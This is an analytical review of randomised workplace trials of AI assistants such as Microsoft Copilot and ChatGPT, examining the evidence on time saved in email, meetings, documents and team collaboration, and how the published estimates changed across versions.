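In the May 2025 version, the estimated saving from access is 1.29 hours over the whole period, with a standard error of 0.19, so plausible values run from about 0.9 to 1.7 hours. The saving appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial, even though weekly use of Copilot declined from its early peak. Many of the people who stopped using it had probably not been saving much time.

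Workers could also have saved time on email by neglecting it, so Dillon and colleagues counted the email conversations each worker replied to within seven days. Before the trial, workers replied to 13.6 a week. A licence lowered this number by an estimated 0.1, well within the range of chance, and the data make an average drop of more than about 2.5% unlikely. In the revision, they also found no change in the number of conversations workers replied to.

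This is fairly good evidence that licensed workers did not neglect their email, but it doesn't show what they wrote, because a careful answer and a one-word acknowledgement both count as a reply. The trial's main email results also omit the number of new messages, so they wouldn't show whether workers used the drafting feature to start many more conversations.

The evidence that Copilot made people reply faster is weak. In the January 2025 report, Dillon and colleagues measured the time between a worker first opening an email and answering it. Licensed workers were 18 minutes (4%) quicker. In the May version, they measured from delivery instead, and the improvement was 11 minutes out of more than 16 hours, which is not statistically significant. Before the trial, licensed workers had by chance replied about 19 minutes more slowly than the control group, so part of the small improvement may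 just be that difference disappearing.

Some of the time saved on email came from evenings and early mornings. The researchers identified the eight hours of the day in which each worker was most active during one month before the trial, and counted email outside those hours as out-of-hours work. The average worker did 2.2 hours of it a week. In the May version, a licence reduced this by 0.3 hours (18 minutes), nearly a quarter of the total saving on email. The revised version also finds that users worked less outside regular hours. This is a clear gain for workers, but an employer who wants more output would have to get it from the remaining hour or so that Copilot freed during the day.

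The January report also broke down its results by industry and seniority, but only for time spent reading, a narrower measure. Access saved similar amounts of time in the four largest industries, between 7 and 13 minutes a week. Construction and manufacturing firms had the lowest take-up, yet their licensed workers saved 10 minutes, close to the 11 minutes in telecommunications, where take-up was highest. With so few firms in each industry, these estimates are too imprecise to show that take-up doesn't matter, but they don't suggest that a few industries produced the overall result.

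The researchers had job titles, which they used to compare staff by seniority, from only some of the firms. Licensed managers opened 10 fewer emails a week, and licensed staff without managerial duties opened 5 fewer. The non-managers replied 44 minutes faster, while managers' reply times did not improve. The reduction in total reading time was not statistically significant in either group on its own. The standard errors also don't account for similarities between colleagues at the same firm and are probably too small, so the difference between managers and other staff is a hypothesis to test elsewhere.

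### Concentration time

Dillon and colleagues also report "concentration time", the total time during a worker's usual eight-hour day that falls in blocks of at least 30 minutes without any Outlook activity. The average worker had 26.2 hours of it a week before the trial. A licence added 1.5 hours according to the November 2025 revision, and 1.44 hours according to the May version.

The logs used to measure "concentration time" show only that the worker was not in Outlook, not that they were concentrating. Time spent in a two-hour meeting or at a long lunch counts as concentration time if the worker's email is closed.

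The measure also tends to rise automatically when email time falls, because the two divide up the same eight-hour day. In May, licensed workers spent 1.29 hours less on email in total and 0.30 hours less outside their usual day. Email during the day therefore fell by 0.99 hours, which accounts for roughly that much of the increase in the measure. The other 0.45 hours came from gaps between sessions that had been shorter than 30 minutes and now formed part of a longer block.

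Only this last part, about 27 minutes a week, adds to the result for email time. It fits the finding that Copilot users handled their email in fewer sessions. Longer stretches without interruption may well be valuable, but adding the 1.5 hours of concentration time to the 1.4 hours of email time, for a total of nearly three hours, would overstate the time Copilot saved.

### Why the published savings differ

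Four versions of the results have appeared, and the effect of use has changed much more than the effect of access. The last column of the table divides the effect of access by the effect of use. The formula for the effect of use implies that this ratio equals the share of licensed workers who count as users minus the share of the control group who do.

| Version | Measure of email time | Effect of access per week | Effect of use per week | Who counts as a user | Access ÷ use |
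|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Time reading messages | 12 minutes (7%) | 31 minutes (18%) | Those who used it at least once a week | 39% |
| April 2025 | Outlook sessions | 1.4 hours | 3 hours (25%) | Those who "used the tool" | about 47% |
| May 2025 | Outlook sessions | 1.29 hours (11%) | 3.56 hours (31%) | Those who used it in at least half the weeks | 36% |
| November 2025 | Outlook sessions | 1.4 hours (12%) | 2 hours (17%) | The 80% of licensed workers who used it, measured in the second half of the trial | about 70% |

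The jump from half an hour to three hours or more came mostly from the new measure. Sessions include writing, searching and the short gaps between messages, so they total about four times the reading time counted in the January report. With January's ratio of 39%, the May version's 1.29-hour effect of access would have implied an effect of use of 3.3 hours. The stricter definition of a user accounts for the rest of the increase to 3.6 hours.

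The estimated saving per user later fell from 3.6 hours to 2 because the November version defined a user more loosely. The May version divided a saving of 129 hours for every 100 licences among about 36 people, while the November version divided about 140 hours among 70. The estimated effect of access rose slightly, perhaps because the revision concentrates on the later months.

The November ratio of about 70% is lower than the 80% share of licensed workers who count as users. Rounding explains some of this gap. Use of Copilot by around one in ten control workers would explain the rest, and some of them did obtain licences during the trial.

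The two-hour estimate is easier to defend than the 3.6-hour one, which is correct only if someone who used Copilot in 40% of weeks saved no time. But the two-hour figure averages light and heavy users. The heaviest users may have saved more, though the random assignment alone isn't enough to estimate how much more.

The effect of access does not depend on who counts as a user. The effect on time in email sessions has stayed between 1.3 and 1.4 hours in every version of the paper, even though the sample and definitions changed. The main uncertainty about that figure is how much of a session is spent working on email.

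### What Microsoft's role puts in doubt

Microsoft, which sells Copilot, recruited the firms through its marketing team, collected the logs and employed three of the paper's four authors at the time of the study. The fourth, Christopher Stanton of Harvard Business School, reports no relevant financial relationships. Dillon and colleagues state that Microsoft reviewed the paper for privacy concerns and that the authors had full discretion over the results.

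The basic comparison requires little trust in Microsoft. The licensed workers and the control group had similar habits before the trial, as expected with random assignment, and Outlook recorded both groups' actions in the same way, so the comparison did not rely on workers' own ratings of Copilot. The researchers also published results unfavourable to the company, including no reduction in meeting time, and their revision cut the most favourable email figure by almost half.

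Microsoft's role matters more for which firms took part. A firm that expected little from Copilot had no reason to join, so the results may be too favourable for employers in general. The published saving also depends on how it is defined. Between January and May 2025, the figure for users rose from 31 minutes to more than three and a half hours, although what the tool did for them had not changed. The researchers explained their definitions each time and had sensible reasons for them, but outside researchers would need access to Microsoft's records to try a different rule, such as ending a session after five minutes instead of 15.

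Microsoft's publicity was more selective than the research. Its *AI Data Drop* featured a consumer goods company where employees with Copilot spent 31% less time reading email and a telecommunications company where they spent 23% less. In the January report, access to Copilot reduced reading time by an average of 7%. When dozens of firms each contribute a small comparison, a few will show large effects by chance, even if the tool works equally well everywhere. Microsoft acknowledged that some organisations had seen larger effects than others.

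Press coverage added to the confusion. In April 2025, ITPro's *Microsoft says workers should believe the hype with AI tools* reported that the trial had given Copilot to 6,000 people and that workers had saved nearly three hours a week. Only half of the 6,000 had received Copilot, and the three hours applied to those who used it. The average saving across everyone with a licence was 1.4 hours. Both figures appear in the April abstract by Dillon and colleagues, which Microsoft's research website was still displaying in September 2026, with three hours as the main result.

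## The 66-firm Copilot experiment: meetings, documents and colleagues

Workers in the 66-firm trial used Copilot in Teams more than in any other program, but access to Copilot did not reduce the time they spent in meetings. Before the trial, the average worker spent 5.2 hours a week in scheduled Teams meetings. In their May 2025 paper, Dillon and colleagues estimate that a licence added 0.08 hours to this, or about five minutes. Given the estimate's margin of error, an average saving of more than half a minute a week is unlikely.

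The results for documents are less certain. In January 2025 the researchers reported that Copilot users finished documents 12% faster. By May they had revised the paper and could no longer distinguish the average effect from zero, although workers with Copilot still seemed to finish co-authored documents faster.

By contrast, licensed workers spent less time on email from the first month. The researchers suggest that people can change their email habits alone, but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The idea is plausible, but this trial was poorly suited to testing it.

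### What happened in meetings

According to Dillon and colleagues, a Copilot licence raised the number of Teams meetings a worker attended by 0.2 a week, from an average of 9.9. Licensed workers did not start skipping meetings and reading the summaries instead, which Microsoft's early study of a missed meeting had suggested could save time.

Licensed workers arrived late to meetings or left early slightly more often. Before the trial, workers joined at least five minutes late or left at least five minutes early in 31% of their meetings. A licence raised this by half a percentage point, which is statistically significant but amounts to one extra late arrival or early exit every 20 weeks. In the January 2025 report, Dillon and colleagues counted late arrivals and early exits separately and found that both rose by 2 to 3%. Some of that increase came from licensed workers having more meetings.

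About two-thirds of the extra meetings had more than eight participants. The increase in these large meetings came almost entirely in the first month after workers received their licences. The researchers suspect that many were training sessions on Copilot. An extra 0.2 meetings of average length would take about six minutes a week, so some of the small rise in meeting time may have been spent learning to use the tool.

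The average may also hide real differences between firms. In the January report, six firms showed statistically significant increases in meeting time, averaging 27 minutes a week, or 13%. Another six showed significant decreases, averaging 25 minutes, or 9%. If Copilot had no effect on meetings at any firm, about three of the 56 would be expected to show a significant change by chance. Twelve did, which suggests that some of the differences are real. But these averages probably overstate the effects, because the firms with the most extreme results are more likely to be ones where chance inflated the estimate.

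It is not clear what distinguished the two sets of firms. A firm's level of Teams use before the trial did not reliably predict whether its meeting time would rise or fall. Access reduced meeting time by eight minutes a week at professional services firms and increased it by eight minutes at telecommunications and technology firms. Both results are barely statistically significant, and they come from tables with well over a hundred estimates.

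The logs also exclude spontaneous calls and in-person meetings held without Teams. In guidance for customers who track such figures, Microsoft (2024) notes that total meetings may rise because staff hold more of them in Teams, perhaps to use Copilot. A meeting that moves from a conference room to Teams would appear in the logs as extra meeting time. The increase was only 0.2 Teams meetings a week, so such moves could hide a saving of several minutes, but not of an hour.

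Copilot may also have helped in ways that meeting time does not reflect. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers may have found it easier to remember what others said, or paid more attention because they no longer had to take notes. Someone who used to spend ten minutes writing up the actions after each meeting could also have saved that time without the meeting becoming shorter. These benefits would explain why people kept using Copilot in Teams, but the trial did not measure them.

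### What "finishing a document faster" means

The main outcome for documents is the time from the first edit until 90% of all edits are complete. Dillon and colleagues count only Word documents on which the worker in the trial made more edits than anyone else. They chose 90% because some files receive stray edits, possibly accidental, long after the real work is over. The 90% point also matched other signs of completion most closely, such as someone attaching the file to an email or printing it to PDF.

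Suppose a worker starts a report at 9:00 on Monday and the file receives 200 edits in total. If the 180th comes at noon on Thursday, the completion time is 75 hours. That includes three nights and all the hours when nobody had the file open.

Among regular Word users in the trial, the average document took 187 hours, or almost eight days, to complete, and nearly all of that was waiting. These workers spent 1.6 hours a week in Word and completed 0.76 documents a week as main editor. They therefore spent at most about two hours in Word on each completed document, since some of their time may have gone on other people's files. A tool that halved those two hours would barely change the 187-hour average unless it also shortened the waiting.

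The trial's document completion times aren't directly comparable with those in Noy and Zhang's laboratory experiment, partly because participants in the laboratory were working the whole time. In the trial, a document might have been finished a day earlier with no less work, or on the same day with much less.

The 90% rule could also make Copilot look slower than it is. If a worker makes 180 edits while drafting on Monday and 20 corrections on Thursday, the document counts as complete on Monday, when 90% of the edits are done. If Copilot produces most of the draft and the worker makes only 20 edits on Monday, the same 20 corrections are half the total, and the document counts as complete on Thursday, even though the worker finishes on Thursday in both cases. This example assumes that the software records a block of generated text as one edit or a few.

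### How the document results weakened

In the January report, Dillon and colleagues found that access to Copilot reduced completion time by about half a day, or 6%. For workers who used it at least once a week, the estimated reduction was almost a day, or 12%. Licensed workers were also the main editors of 5% more Word documents and read 6% more of their colleagues' documents while these were still being written.

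According to the report, the average completion time fell mainly because workers finished more documents within a week. The number that took longer than a week did not fall. Extra short documents can lower an average without anyone finishing a given document sooner. For example, a worker who completes one document in 14 days and another in two averages eight days. If the worker then completes a second two-day document, the average falls to six, although the longest still took 14 days.

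Additional short documents probably don't explain the whole result, though. Licensed workers completed about 3% more documents. Even if the additional ones had taken no time, they would have lowered the average completion time by less than 3%, under half of the 6% drop the researchers found. So if the January figures are accurate, workers did finish some documents sooner.

The May version clusters its standard errors by firm, unlike the January one. It also limits the document results to 2,525 workers who used Word regularly before the trial, defined as those above the median both in time spent in Word and in documents for which they were the main editor. The medians were only a quarter of an hour and 0.16 documents a week because many people in the trial hardly used Word.

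| Version and type of document | Average completion time | Effect of access | Standard error | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, all documents | 180 hours | −11 hours (6%) | 4 hours | −22 hours (12%) |
| May 2025, all documents | 187 hours | −5 hours (3%) | 7 hours | −10 hours (5%) |
| May 2025, several authors | 288 hours | −42 hours (14%) | 16 hours | −73 hours (25%) |
| May 2025, one author | 158 hours | +1 hour | 8 hours | +1 hour |

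The overall effect estimated in May is less than half the size of the January estimate and smaller than its standard error. Plausible values range from a reduction of 19 hours to an increase of 9, which includes January's 11-hour reduction. The evidence that documents were completed faster is therefore weaker than it had seemed, but the May analysis doesn't show that the effect is zero.

The abstracts don't closely reflect this change. In April, Dillon and colleagues wrote that users "seemed" to complete documents faster. They dropped "seemed" from the May abstract, although in the paper itself they call the evidence suggestive and say that the average result is compatible with no effect.

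### Documents with several authors

The one clear document result in the May version is that access to Copilot cut 42 hours from the time taken to complete files that at least one colleague also edited. These files took 12 days on average. The result remains statistically significant after the correction for testing many outcomes. Dillon and colleagues suggest that documents with several authors offer more scope for savings because they take longer. Workers may also be more comfortable asking Copilot to track colleagues' edits and unfinished tasks than to draft text for them.

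The 42-hour estimate may be too high. Before anyone had Copilot, workers who would later get licences took an average of 299 hours over these documents, and the control group took 276. Difference-in-differences subtracts this 23-hour gap, which is right if the gap was a lasting difference between the two groups. But if the gap arose by chance from a few slow documents, it would have disappeared anyway, and the estimate wrongly includes that change in Copilot's effect.

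Before they received licences, the licensed workers took 23 hours longer than the control group to finish documents with more than one author, so the estimated 42-hour reduction left them about 18 hours faster, or 7%. They had already been 11 hours faster on documents with one author, so an estimated effect of roughly zero left them about 10 hours faster, or 6%. Random allocation also makes it fair to compare only the later averages, and that comparison would give licensed workers much the same advantage on both types of document.

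This arithmetic is approximate because the published averages weight workers differently from the regression. The earlier gaps were also probably partly chance and partly real, so the best estimate for documents with several authors is between 18 and 42 hours. But much of the contrast between shared and solo documents could come from who happened to have slow documents before the trial.

The mix of documents may have changed as well. Licensed workers completed 9% more documents with several authors. If the extra documents were quick to finish, they lowered the average time, but by the same reasoning as before they could explain a reduction of at most 8%, not the full 14%. A worker who finishes a draft early might also ask a colleague to look it over. If the colleague typed a comment into the text, it would count as an edit, and a quick solo document would become a quick shared one. That would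 lower the average for shared documents even if Copilot had not sped up any existing collaboration.

In the abstract of the November 2025 revision, the researchers no longer report that workers completed documents faster. They say they detected no change in the quantity or mix of workers' tasks, apart from the time individuals saved on email and outside regular hours.

### More meetings, or no agreement to change them

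Dillon and colleagues offer two explanations for why email time fell while time in meetings and in Word did not. One is that people may do more of something when a tool makes it quicker. If Copilot turns a discussion into usable notes, a team might brainstorm in a meeting instead of exchanging comments over several days. Time spent in new meetings could then offset the time saved on existing ones.

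In the January report, Dillon and colleagues describe a change reported by one of Microsoft's customers. Staff used to write certain documents by taking turns, each adding a section. They now meet to discuss the topic, and Copilot drafts the document from the transcript. The extra meeting may be worthwhile because it replaces several rounds of writing.

The other explanation is that some changes require coordination. A worker can decide alone to read email summaries or clear the inbox twice a day, but shortening a weekly meeting requires the other participants to agree, and taking on more documents usually requires a manager to reassign work. Most colleagues of the licensed workers didn't have Copilot, and in 2023 almost no company had a plan for reorganising work around such tools.

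The researchers prefer the coordination explanation. They argue that if new meetings were offsetting the time saved, the types of meeting people attended should have changed. For example, regular team meetings might have become shorter or less frequent, with more one-off discussions. Before the trial, workers spent 2.3 hours a week in recurring meetings. A licence changed this by an estimated 1.5 minutes, and a fall of more than about a minute is unlikely. The number of recurring meetings rose by 2% rather than falling.

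The average meeting lasted about 31 minutes with or without a Copilot licence, which is also evidence against the simplest form of the demand explanation. If Copilot had made every meeting 10% shorter, workers would have had to attend 11% more meetings to keep their total meeting time unchanged, but they attended 2% more.

However, meetings usually fill the time booked for them. If Copilot helps a team get through its agenda faster, the team may use the last ten minutes for another topic. The team would be doing more because Copilot saved it time, but the logs would show a meeting of the same type and length. The meeting data make it unlikely that workers replaced many old meetings with new ones, but they can't show whether people got more done in their meetings.

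The evidence on documents is too imprecise to rule out either explanation. If workers wrote more because writing had become easier, the number of completed documents should rise. Among regular Word users, it rose by an estimated 4%, but the data are consistent with both no change and a 10% increase. Time spent in Word rose by an estimated 7%, also with a wide margin of error. Dillon and colleagues interpret these results as showing that workers did not take on different responsibilities. They may be right, but both estimates suggest more writing, as does the significant increase in documents with several authors.

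The faster completion of shared documents is also hard to reconcile with the theory that work involving colleagues is the hardest to change. The researchers respond that a worker can use Copilot alone to keep up with other people's edits. On this view, a change is harder to make if colleagues must agree to it, but not merely because they are involved in the work. The distinction is reasonable, but the researchers drew it after seeing the results, and it makes the theory harder to disprove.

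The half-hour weekly changes in meeting time at some firms are also hard to explain. If people needed widespread access to Copilot to change their meetings, a few hundred licences should not have reduced meeting time by 9% at any firm. Either some of those reductions were due to chance, or some workers found ways to cut meetings when few colleagues had the tool.

Both explanations depend on Copilot making meetings more productive. But it may not save much time during a meeting, because people still have to listen, argue and decide, and the summary arrives only afterwards. If so, meeting time would stay the same even if everyone had Copilot and agreed to change.

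### Comparing workers by their colleagues' access

If coordination is the obstacle, Copilot should have larger effects where more colleagues have it. To test this, Dillon et al. used the logs to identify each worker's close colleagues. For every pair of workers, they measured meetings, calls, emails, chats and shared documents, divided each measure by the firm's average, and added the results, so a pair with average contact on all five measures scores 5. They counted pairs who scored above 8 as close colleagues, up to 15 per person. The average worker had seven.

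They then split workers into two groups at the median share of close colleagues with a licence, which was 11.9%. The table shows the estimated effect of access in each group.

| Outcome | Below-median share of colleagues with licences | Above-median share |
|---|---|---|
| Email time per week | −1.16 hours | −1.43 hours |
| Meeting time per week | +8 minutes | +2 minutes |
| Recurring meeting time per week | +4 minutes | −1 minute |
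| Completion time, documents with several authors | −18 hours | −54 hours |
| Completed documents per week | +0.04 | +0.02 |

None of the differences between the half of workers with more licensed colleagues and the half with fewer is statistically significant, though most fit the coordination explanation. Workers with more licensed colleagues spent less additional time in meetings and finished shared documents sooner. The difference for shared documents is 36 hours, with a standard error of roughly 30. The five-minute difference in recurring meetings is the closest to significance, but it is one of 14 comparisons.

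The researchers suggest that the lack of clear differences could mean a firm's overall strategy matters more than coordination within a team. They also acknowledge that the trial may have been unable to detect team effects, because even in the upper half only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average. Many workers in that half had just one licensed colleague. In a weekly meeting of eight people, two or three licences may not be enough to change how the group works.

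A rough calculation shows that the comparison could easily miss a real difference. Suppose that giving Copilot to everyone would cut meeting time by 10%, or about half an hour a week, and that the saving grows in proportion to the share of colleagues who have it. The effects in the two halves would then differ by about 8 to 11 minutes. Given the standard errors in the May paper, the difference would need to be at least about 10 minutes to be statistically significant. If meeting time doesn't change until most of a team has the tool, the effects in the two halves would not differ at all.

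The two halves also differed in other ways, because the lottery did not determine who had many licensed colleagues. Before the trial, workers in the upper half spent 5.8 hours a week in Teams meetings, compared with 4.6 in the lower half, and answered more email conversations. A difference between the halves could therefore reflect the kind of work people did rather than their colleagues' access to Copilot.

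Usage patterns give some indirect support to the idea that colleagues matter. At firms where few licensed workers used Copilot, those who did were especially likely to use it in Outlook. At firms with higher take-up, a larger share used it in Teams, and they used it there more often. The researchers infer that Copilot may be more valuable in meetings when several participants have it. But workers who spent more time in meetings also used Copilot in more weeks, so the pattern could also arise because some firms hold more meetings.

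The most serious problem is spillover within shared meetings, which a larger sample would not solve. Suppose a team of eight with three licences cuts its weekly meeting from an hour to 45 minutes because Copilot now produces the list of actions. Everyone saves 15 minutes, including any members of the control group, so the trial would show no effect of Copilot on that meeting. Splitting the sample by how many colleagues have licences doesn't help, because control workers in the half with more licensed colleagues would share the same savings. A trial would have to compare whole teams to detect such a change.

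## Trials that gave the assistant to teams or changed the training

The 66-firm trial spread its licences thinly, so it couldn't show what happens when people who work together all have the assistant. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller trial that may come closer. It involved 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. One group used an AI assistant for three months, while a control group worked as before. The employees with the assistant gained many more connections with colleagues and handled more projects. It is unclear whether the researchers randomly assigned whole teams or individual members, which affects what the trial can show about teamwork.

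The assistant ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and could search the firm's records. Employees could ask it about a customer's history, a product's specifications or an internal procedure, according to HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* (2026), which summarises the study and is the source of the detailed figures used here. The firm's leaders endorsed the assistant, and employees received training in it. The results therefore reflect the endorsement and training as well as the software.

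### Counting connections

The main outcome was degree centrality, the number of people a worker is connected to. Researchers usually measure it by asking employees to name the colleagues they work with and those they go to for knowledge. If a worker names five people and eight people name her, she has five outgoing connections and eight incoming ones. More than 95% of the employees in this trial answered the survey. A high response rate matters because the data are missing all the outgoing connections of anyone who doesn't answer.

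Over the three months, employees with the assistant gained an average of 7.8 collaboration connections, compared with 1.1 in the control group. For knowledge-sharing connections, the gains were 5.2 and 0.8. Both incoming and outgoing connections increased. The 5.2 figure is slightly less certain because the text of HCL Review gives it as the average for everyone with the assistant, but a table lists it under specialists.

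The specialists were technical support staff, and the generalists were sales staff. Specialists gained more knowledge-sharing connections, mainly because more colleagues came to them for help. Generalists gained more in output, handling about 3.6 more projects each. That increase was roughly 2.5 projects larger than the one for specialists, which implies that each specialist handled about one extra project. The figures don't measure the size of the projects or how well they went.

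The assistant may have been able to answer routine questions but not replace deep expertise, which would have made the experts more valuable. The sales staff's extra projects might also explain the pattern. Someone who takes on three or four more projects probably has more technical questions, so more people would contact support staff even if the assistant hadn't made the support staff better sources of knowledge.

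The researchers have changed their explanation. In the earlier abstract, they proposed that the assistant acts as a "translator" that makes collaboration easier. In the revised version, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, they propose instead that the assistant automates some of a worker's tasks and frees up time for collaboration. Both abstracts report the same results, so the experiment probably doesn't show which explanation is right.

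When someone with the assistant connects with someone in the control group, both groups' totals rise by one. If the groups were about the same size, these connections can explain only about 1.1 of the 7.8 new connections, unless control workers were also losing touch with each other. The other 6.7 must have linked two people who both had the assistant, or reached people outside the experiment if the survey included them.

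This may be because employees with the assistant found it easier to work with others who used the same tool, or because they met at the training sessions and swapped tips afterwards. If the assistant had simply made them more useful to talk to, control workers would have sought them out too. The pattern also makes the incoming connections a weaker check on people's own answers. If most of the new connections were between people with the assistant, the people at both ends had heard the firm's leaders promote it and may have been inclined to report more collaboration.

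### Whole teams or individual members

In the earlier abstract, the researchers write that they randomly assigned "42 teams" to use the assistant or continue as usual. In the revision, they write that they assigned "members of 42 teams". The change may be a correction, but it leaves unclear whether they assigned whole teams or individuals, since assigning a whole team also assigns its members.

If the researchers assigned whole teams, everyone in a team with the assistant could use it. In the 66-firm trial, whole teams almost never had access. Spillovers could still pass between teams, because the average team had only seven or eight people. If each colleague counts once, a worker who gained 7.8 connections must have gained some of them outside the team.

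Assigning teams would also have made the estimates less precise. If a tenth of the variation in an outcome lies between teams, these 316 people provide about as much information as 190 assigned individually. Teammates tend to know the same people, so the share could be much higher for connections. If it were half, the 316 would provide about as much information as 74. The reported differences in connections are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the p-values can be trusted only if the calculation allowed for similarities between teammates.

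If the researchers assigned the assistant to individuals, about half of a typical team had it. Control workers could have benefited from a teammate's better answers, and the assistant could have caused some of their 1.1 new connections. The trial would then still be evidence that an assistant changes whom people work with, but it would provide little evidence of what happens when a whole team has one.

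### A meeting that Copilot writes up

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested a method of drafting documents from a meeting transcript, much like one a Microsoft customer had described to Dillon and colleagues. The participants were 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Copilot. Pairs instructed to use the method produced worse documents than pairs who could work as they liked, and more than a quarter of the instructed pairs produced no document. The researchers all work for Microsoft, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

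The employees had signed up for a day of AI training. The researchers formed 194 pairs, mostly of people from the same part of the business, and randomly assigned half of them to each of two versions of the day. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their department. The control pairs did this in the morning and could use Copilot however they chose. The other pairs did it in the afternoon and had to meet on Teams, discuss the plan and ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

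Later in each session, everyone worked alone on a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. The morning group first learned about Copilot's features and how to write basic prompts. The afternoon group's training presented AI as a "thought partner" and encouraged people to treat Copilot like a smart intern, giving it context and asking follow-up questions, instead of using it like a search engine.

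| Outcome | Morning: free use, basic training | Afternoon: required method, partner training |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that submitted a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score for the plan, out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length of the plan | 740 words | 454 words |
| People who submitted an individual response | 123 of 194 | 87 of 194 |
| Average score for the response, out of 20 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
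| Perfect scores, as a share of submitted responses | 62% | 77% |
| Perfect scores, as a share of everyone assigned | 39% | 35% |

The language model GPT-4o-mini graded the documents and tended to give longer ones higher scores. Adjusting for length reduces the difference between the plans from 5.0 points to 3.3. Human graders, who marked a sample without knowing which group had written each document, gave lower marks than the model but ranked the plans in a similar order and also favoured the morning group.

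The missing plans are unlikely to explain the difference either. If the strongest afternoon pairs failed to submit, the comparison would understate how well the method worked. To allow for this, Farach and colleagues removed the best 24% of the morning plans, which made the submission rates equal. The morning group still led by 3.3 points.

The time of day is a more serious problem, because every pair told to use the method worked in the afternoon. The researchers point out that the difference is nearly three times the largest time-of-day effect found in research on mental performance. But that research is about people's alertness, so it doesn't cover problems such as a slower network or tired organisers, which the researchers accept could have contributed.

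Many of the afternoon pairs never used the method. Of the 165 people in that group who answered the survey, 77 couldn't meet their partner online, 51 met but used Copilot separately, and only 37 followed the instructions. Among the pairs that submitted a plan, those who followed the instructions averaged 12.5 points, and those who couldn't meet averaged 12.3. Morning pairs averaged 17.2 in the same analysis.

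The pairs who drafted from a conversation scored nearly the same as the pairs who never managed to do so. If drafting this way were itself harmful, the pairs who didn't do it should have scored higher. This suggests that lost time, or something else about the afternoon, caused much of the harm. The comparison is only a hint, since the pairs who managed to meet may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

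The method also had little chance to help on this task. Talking a plan through is most useful when partners know different things, but the researchers had mostly paired people from the same function, and the conversation used up part of a strict half-hour. The result is a good reason not to force this method on people for short tasks, especially over an unreliable connection, but it is much weaker evidence about teams that choose to write a long report this way.

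### Training people to treat AI as a partner

In the researchers' planned comparison, on the individual task, the group with the partner training scored 0.8 points higher on average, which is well within the range of chance. The comparison had little power to detect an improvement because 68% of all responses received full marks. The people who checked a sample gave much lower scores than the model, averaging 11.8 out of 20 compared with 17.3.

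After seeing how many responses had full marks, Farach and colleagues compared the share of perfect scores instead. Among submitted responses, that share was 15 percentage points higher with the partner training, a statistically significant difference. But fewer than half of the people given that training submitted anything. Counting everyone assigned to each group, 35% of those with the partner training produced a perfect response, compared with 39% of the others. The researchers calculated that, depending on who dropped out, the training's effect on the share of perfect scores could be anywhere from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 31.

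The results for beliefs are similarly weak. Participants rated statements about AI on a five-point scale between the two tasks and again at the end. Willingness to explore and experiment with AI rose by 0.26 points in the partner-training group and fell by 0.02 in the other. Belief in AI as a thought partner, which the training was meant to strengthen, rose by 0.24 points in the partner-training group and 0.08 in the other, but this difference is not statistically significant.

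Even the clearer result on experimentation may not be due to the training. The afternoon group's ratings were already lower before the training began, apparently because the pair task had frustrated people, so the group may only have been returning to its earlier opinion of AI. None of the differences was significant once the researchers adjusted for the lower starting ratings.

The effects of the two interventions can't be separated, because everyone who received the partner training had just been through the required method, and nobody received only one of them. The training might have worked well but had its benefit cancelled by frustration, or it might have done nothing. Adding one group with only the required method and another with only the partner training would have solved this. The pair task came before the training, so it avoids this problem, but it shares the problem of the morning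 and afternoon sessions.

### Training at Scania

A trial at the Swedish truck maker Scania separated training from access more cleanly. The Stockholm School of Economics' *GenAI at work*, which reports preliminary results, says researchers randomly divided employees into three groups: one with no access to ChatGPT through the trial, one with access, and one with access and an offer of structured training. The trial lasted about six months in late 2024 and early 2025.

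Take-up was high, with about 70% of participants using the tool weekly. In the 66-firm trial, by comparison, the average licensed worker used Copilot in 41% of weeks. Still, some people who had access but no training struggled to find a use for the tool. One director told the researchers, "I'm very lost, and the people around me are lost too."

Half of the employees who were offered training attended. With training, 12% of employees were heavy users and 1% never used the tool, compared with 7% and 5% without it. It is unclear from the published summary whether the figures with training cover everyone who was offered it or only those who attended. If they cover everyone who was offered it, random assignment makes the comparison fair, and the offer raised heavy use by 5 percentage points. The increase would be about 10 points among those who attended, assuming the offer changed nothing for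 those who stayed away. If the figures cover only those who attended, part of the difference may exist because keener employees chose to go.

The researchers also asked participants for ideas on urban air quality and on composing music. The groups with AI produced around three times as many ideas as the control group, and judges who didn't know who had used AI rated their ideas more highly. The researchers chose these tasks, so the results are weak evidence of output in the participants' own jobs. The summary doesn't report whether training increased the number or quality of ideas.

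The threefold difference is hard to reconcile with the finding that around half of the control group used generative AI for the innovation tasks anyway. If those workers had benefited as much as the licensed ones, the control group would have produced at least half as many ideas per person as the licensed group, and the difference would have been at most twofold. Either the control workers who used AI got much less out of their tools, or the comparison left some of them out.

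In its wider rollout of ChatGPT, Scania introduced the tool to staff in teams rather than training them individually, according to OpenAI, which supplies it. Scania's chief information officer credits AI with making work faster and better. But the rollout had no control group, so it can't show whether introducing ChatGPT to whole teams worked better than training the same people separately.

### When everyone has the assistant

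Dillon and colleagues suspected a coordination problem at the 66 firms. It should have been smaller at Gap, where everyone had Copilot and the organisers told the afternoon pairs exactly how to work together. Yet nearly half of the people in that group whose answers are known couldn't get into a call with their partner. Giving everyone a licence removes one obstacle to changing shared work, but people still have to find a time, get the technology working and agree on what to do.

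The European trial is more encouraging, especially if it did assign whole teams. But the number of connections is a poor measure of whether shared work improved, because seven more contacts could mean that knowledge spreads more easily through the firm or that people interrupt each other more. The extra projects suggest a real benefit, but the reported results don't include time spent in meetings or on shared documents. An assistant could also reduce the need to work together. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI performed as well as two-person teams without it.

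An office trial could test most directly whether meetings change only once most of a team has the assistant by randomly varying how many members of each team have it. The laboratory experiment in *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024) gave 122 teams either no access to ChatGPT, one point of access for the team or one for each member. An office version would need many teams, and it would have to run for several months so that people had time to develop new habits, which the 30-minute exercise at Gap did not allow.

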